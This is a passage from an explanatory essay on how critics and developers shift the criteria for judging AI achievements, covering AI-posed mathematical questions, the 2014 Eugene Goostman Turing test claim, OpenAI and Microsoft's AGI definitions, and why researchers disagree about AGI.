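Wood does well on the first question because she helped write the companion paper that explains the result. On the second, anyone could have noticed before May 2026 that most experts were trying to prove Erdős right, but apparently nobody used this to argue that the problem would be a poor test of AI. The third question hardly applies, since Wood was explaining why the problem had stayed open and did not announce a new standard for AI.

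Bloom had said beforehand that it would take an idea people could not come up with to surprise him. So when he and his colleagues traced the model's ideas to existing mathematics, he was applying his old criterion rather than switching to a new one.

The general complaint that the AI "only combined known ideas" is much weaker, because critics could say the same of nearly any proof. To make it a fair criterion, they would have to say how new an idea must be and who will judge. Otherwise they could redefine "new" to exclude each AI result, as the students in Lakatos's classroom redefine "polyhedron" to exclude counterexamples.

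#### Posing a question like Riemann's

A colleague told Häggström that AI has never come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. He does not seem to have admitted that solving it was itself a creative achievement, and he dismissed the idea that any AI text or image could be even remotely creative.

The second question favors the colleague. Mathematicians valued good questions long before AI existed. One of the theses Georg Cantor defended for his doctorate in 1867 was that in mathematics the art of asking questions is worth more than the art of solving them. A skeptic could reasonably have said in 2020 that solving famous problems would not test an AI's ability to ask good questions.

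The difficulty is the phrase "on a par with." Häggström replies that a question becomes prestigious through a social process that takes years, while the best models have been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing in 1859, and David Hilbert put it on his famous list of problems in 1900. If an AI posed an equally deep question today and mathematicians took as long to recognize it, we would find out in 2067. The complaint is true for now, but it would be true even if AI were highly creative.

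Machines have posed worthwhile questions. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about graphs, and several mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on some of them.

The colleague could restate the complaint as a prediction that could be proved wrong within a year. Suppose number theorists rate 100 new research questions, 50 from an AI and 50 from people, without knowing which are which. The colleague predicts that none of the ten highest-rated questions will be the AI's. If the AI's questions were as good as the human ones, that would happen by chance only about once in 1,700 tries. A correct prediction would be strong evidence for the colleague's view, at least about questions whose value experts can recognize early.

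### When developers lower the target

Developers and their supporters can also make a criterion easier to meet. In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer to pass the Turing test. At an event at the Royal Society in London, it had persuaded 33 percent of the judges that it was human. The organizers set the pass mark at 30 percent, a figure they took from Turing's 1950 forecast. But Turing was predicting how well computers would do, and he did not say that a machine that fooled 30 percent of people could think.

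The program's developers had also made the judges' task harder by presenting it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The announcement does badly on the first question because it treated a weaker test as the original. GPT-4.5 also needed instructions to play a character. When it had none, questioners took it for the human only 36 percent of the time, though that would still have been a pass in 2014.

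More money depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits.

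This is a documented redefinition, though not clearly a lower target. An AI could earn that much from advertising and programming while remaining worse than people at most jobs. It could also outperform people at nearly everything and earn little because rivals sold the same service cheaply. Profit is also much easier to measure, which is a legitimate reason for a contract to use it. OpenAI would be lowering the target if it reached the profit figure and then told the public it had built what the charter describes.

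The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less." The Verge reported this under the headline "Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI." In its charter, OpenAI treats AGI as so momentous that it promises to stop competing with any responsible rival that comes close to building it first, and to start helping that rival. An AGI that matters much less does not sound like the same achievement, and describing it that way made it easier to declare AGI reached, though Altman had not done so.

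The wording mattered because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to resist. According to Scientific American, the companies revised their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if the panel confirms it. These changes remove much of the incentive on both sides, but the panel will still have to decide what counts as AGI.

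Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares a definition from a company that profits from a particular verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be good, but outsiders have reason to check it. He therefore proposes recording who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. These questions are also useful for skeptics' criteria, since a critic's reputation can depend on AI falling short.

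### Why researchers still disagree

Even careful people with nothing to gain reach different verdicts, partly because "general intelligence" has no agreed meaning. Aguilera Briones applied six approaches to the claim that AI systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts might differ now.

| What the approach considers | Is the claim correct? |
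|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level on a scale of depth and breadth of ability | No |
| Match with a person's profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labor | Unclear without evidence from the job market |
| None, because the term is not useful | No verdict |

The claim is appealing largely because it mixes two of these definitions. "A well-educated adult" comes from a demanding definition that requires AI to match such a person's whole range of mental abilities, including forming long-term memories. "Outperform on many tasks" is a far easier condition, which leading models had met. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that others still need to repeat the exercise.

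Small differences in a definition can greatly change forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines. A skeptic who quotes the second date and an optimist who quotes the first may seem to disagree by 69 years, even though both rely on the same respondents.

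Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think these disputes partly reflect different values, because people disagree about which abilities are worth having in a machine. They recommend replacing the goal of AGI with several specific goals. In an essay for Edge, McCorduck likewise wrote that the definition of thinking is a social matter and not a scientific one. If they are right, experiments can settle what AI can do but not whether it is generally intelligent.

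*Summits and Goalposts* cites an argument by the policy researcher Helen Toner that "AGI" was a useful term around 2006 because it distinguished a distant, general kind of AI from programs that only filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the term no longer identifies one clear goal.

Human skills tend to develop together, so a person who can do research-level mathematics can almost certainly compare two decimals. AI's abilities are more uneven. Nguyen notes that AI systems have solved research-level problems and yet asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An optimist can therefore always choose a task on which AI is superhuman, and a skeptic can choose one on which it fails, without either misreporting anything. Nguyen suggests that having separate words for the different aspects of intelligence would make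 debates clearer.

Better terms would not end the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organization, and with the same data often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. They can agree about everything AI does today and still disagree about how soon its weaknesses will disappear. Someone who expects them to disappear as quickly as the weakness in mathematics did will predict that AGI is near, while someone who thinks mathematics was unusually easy to automate will expect a much longer wait.
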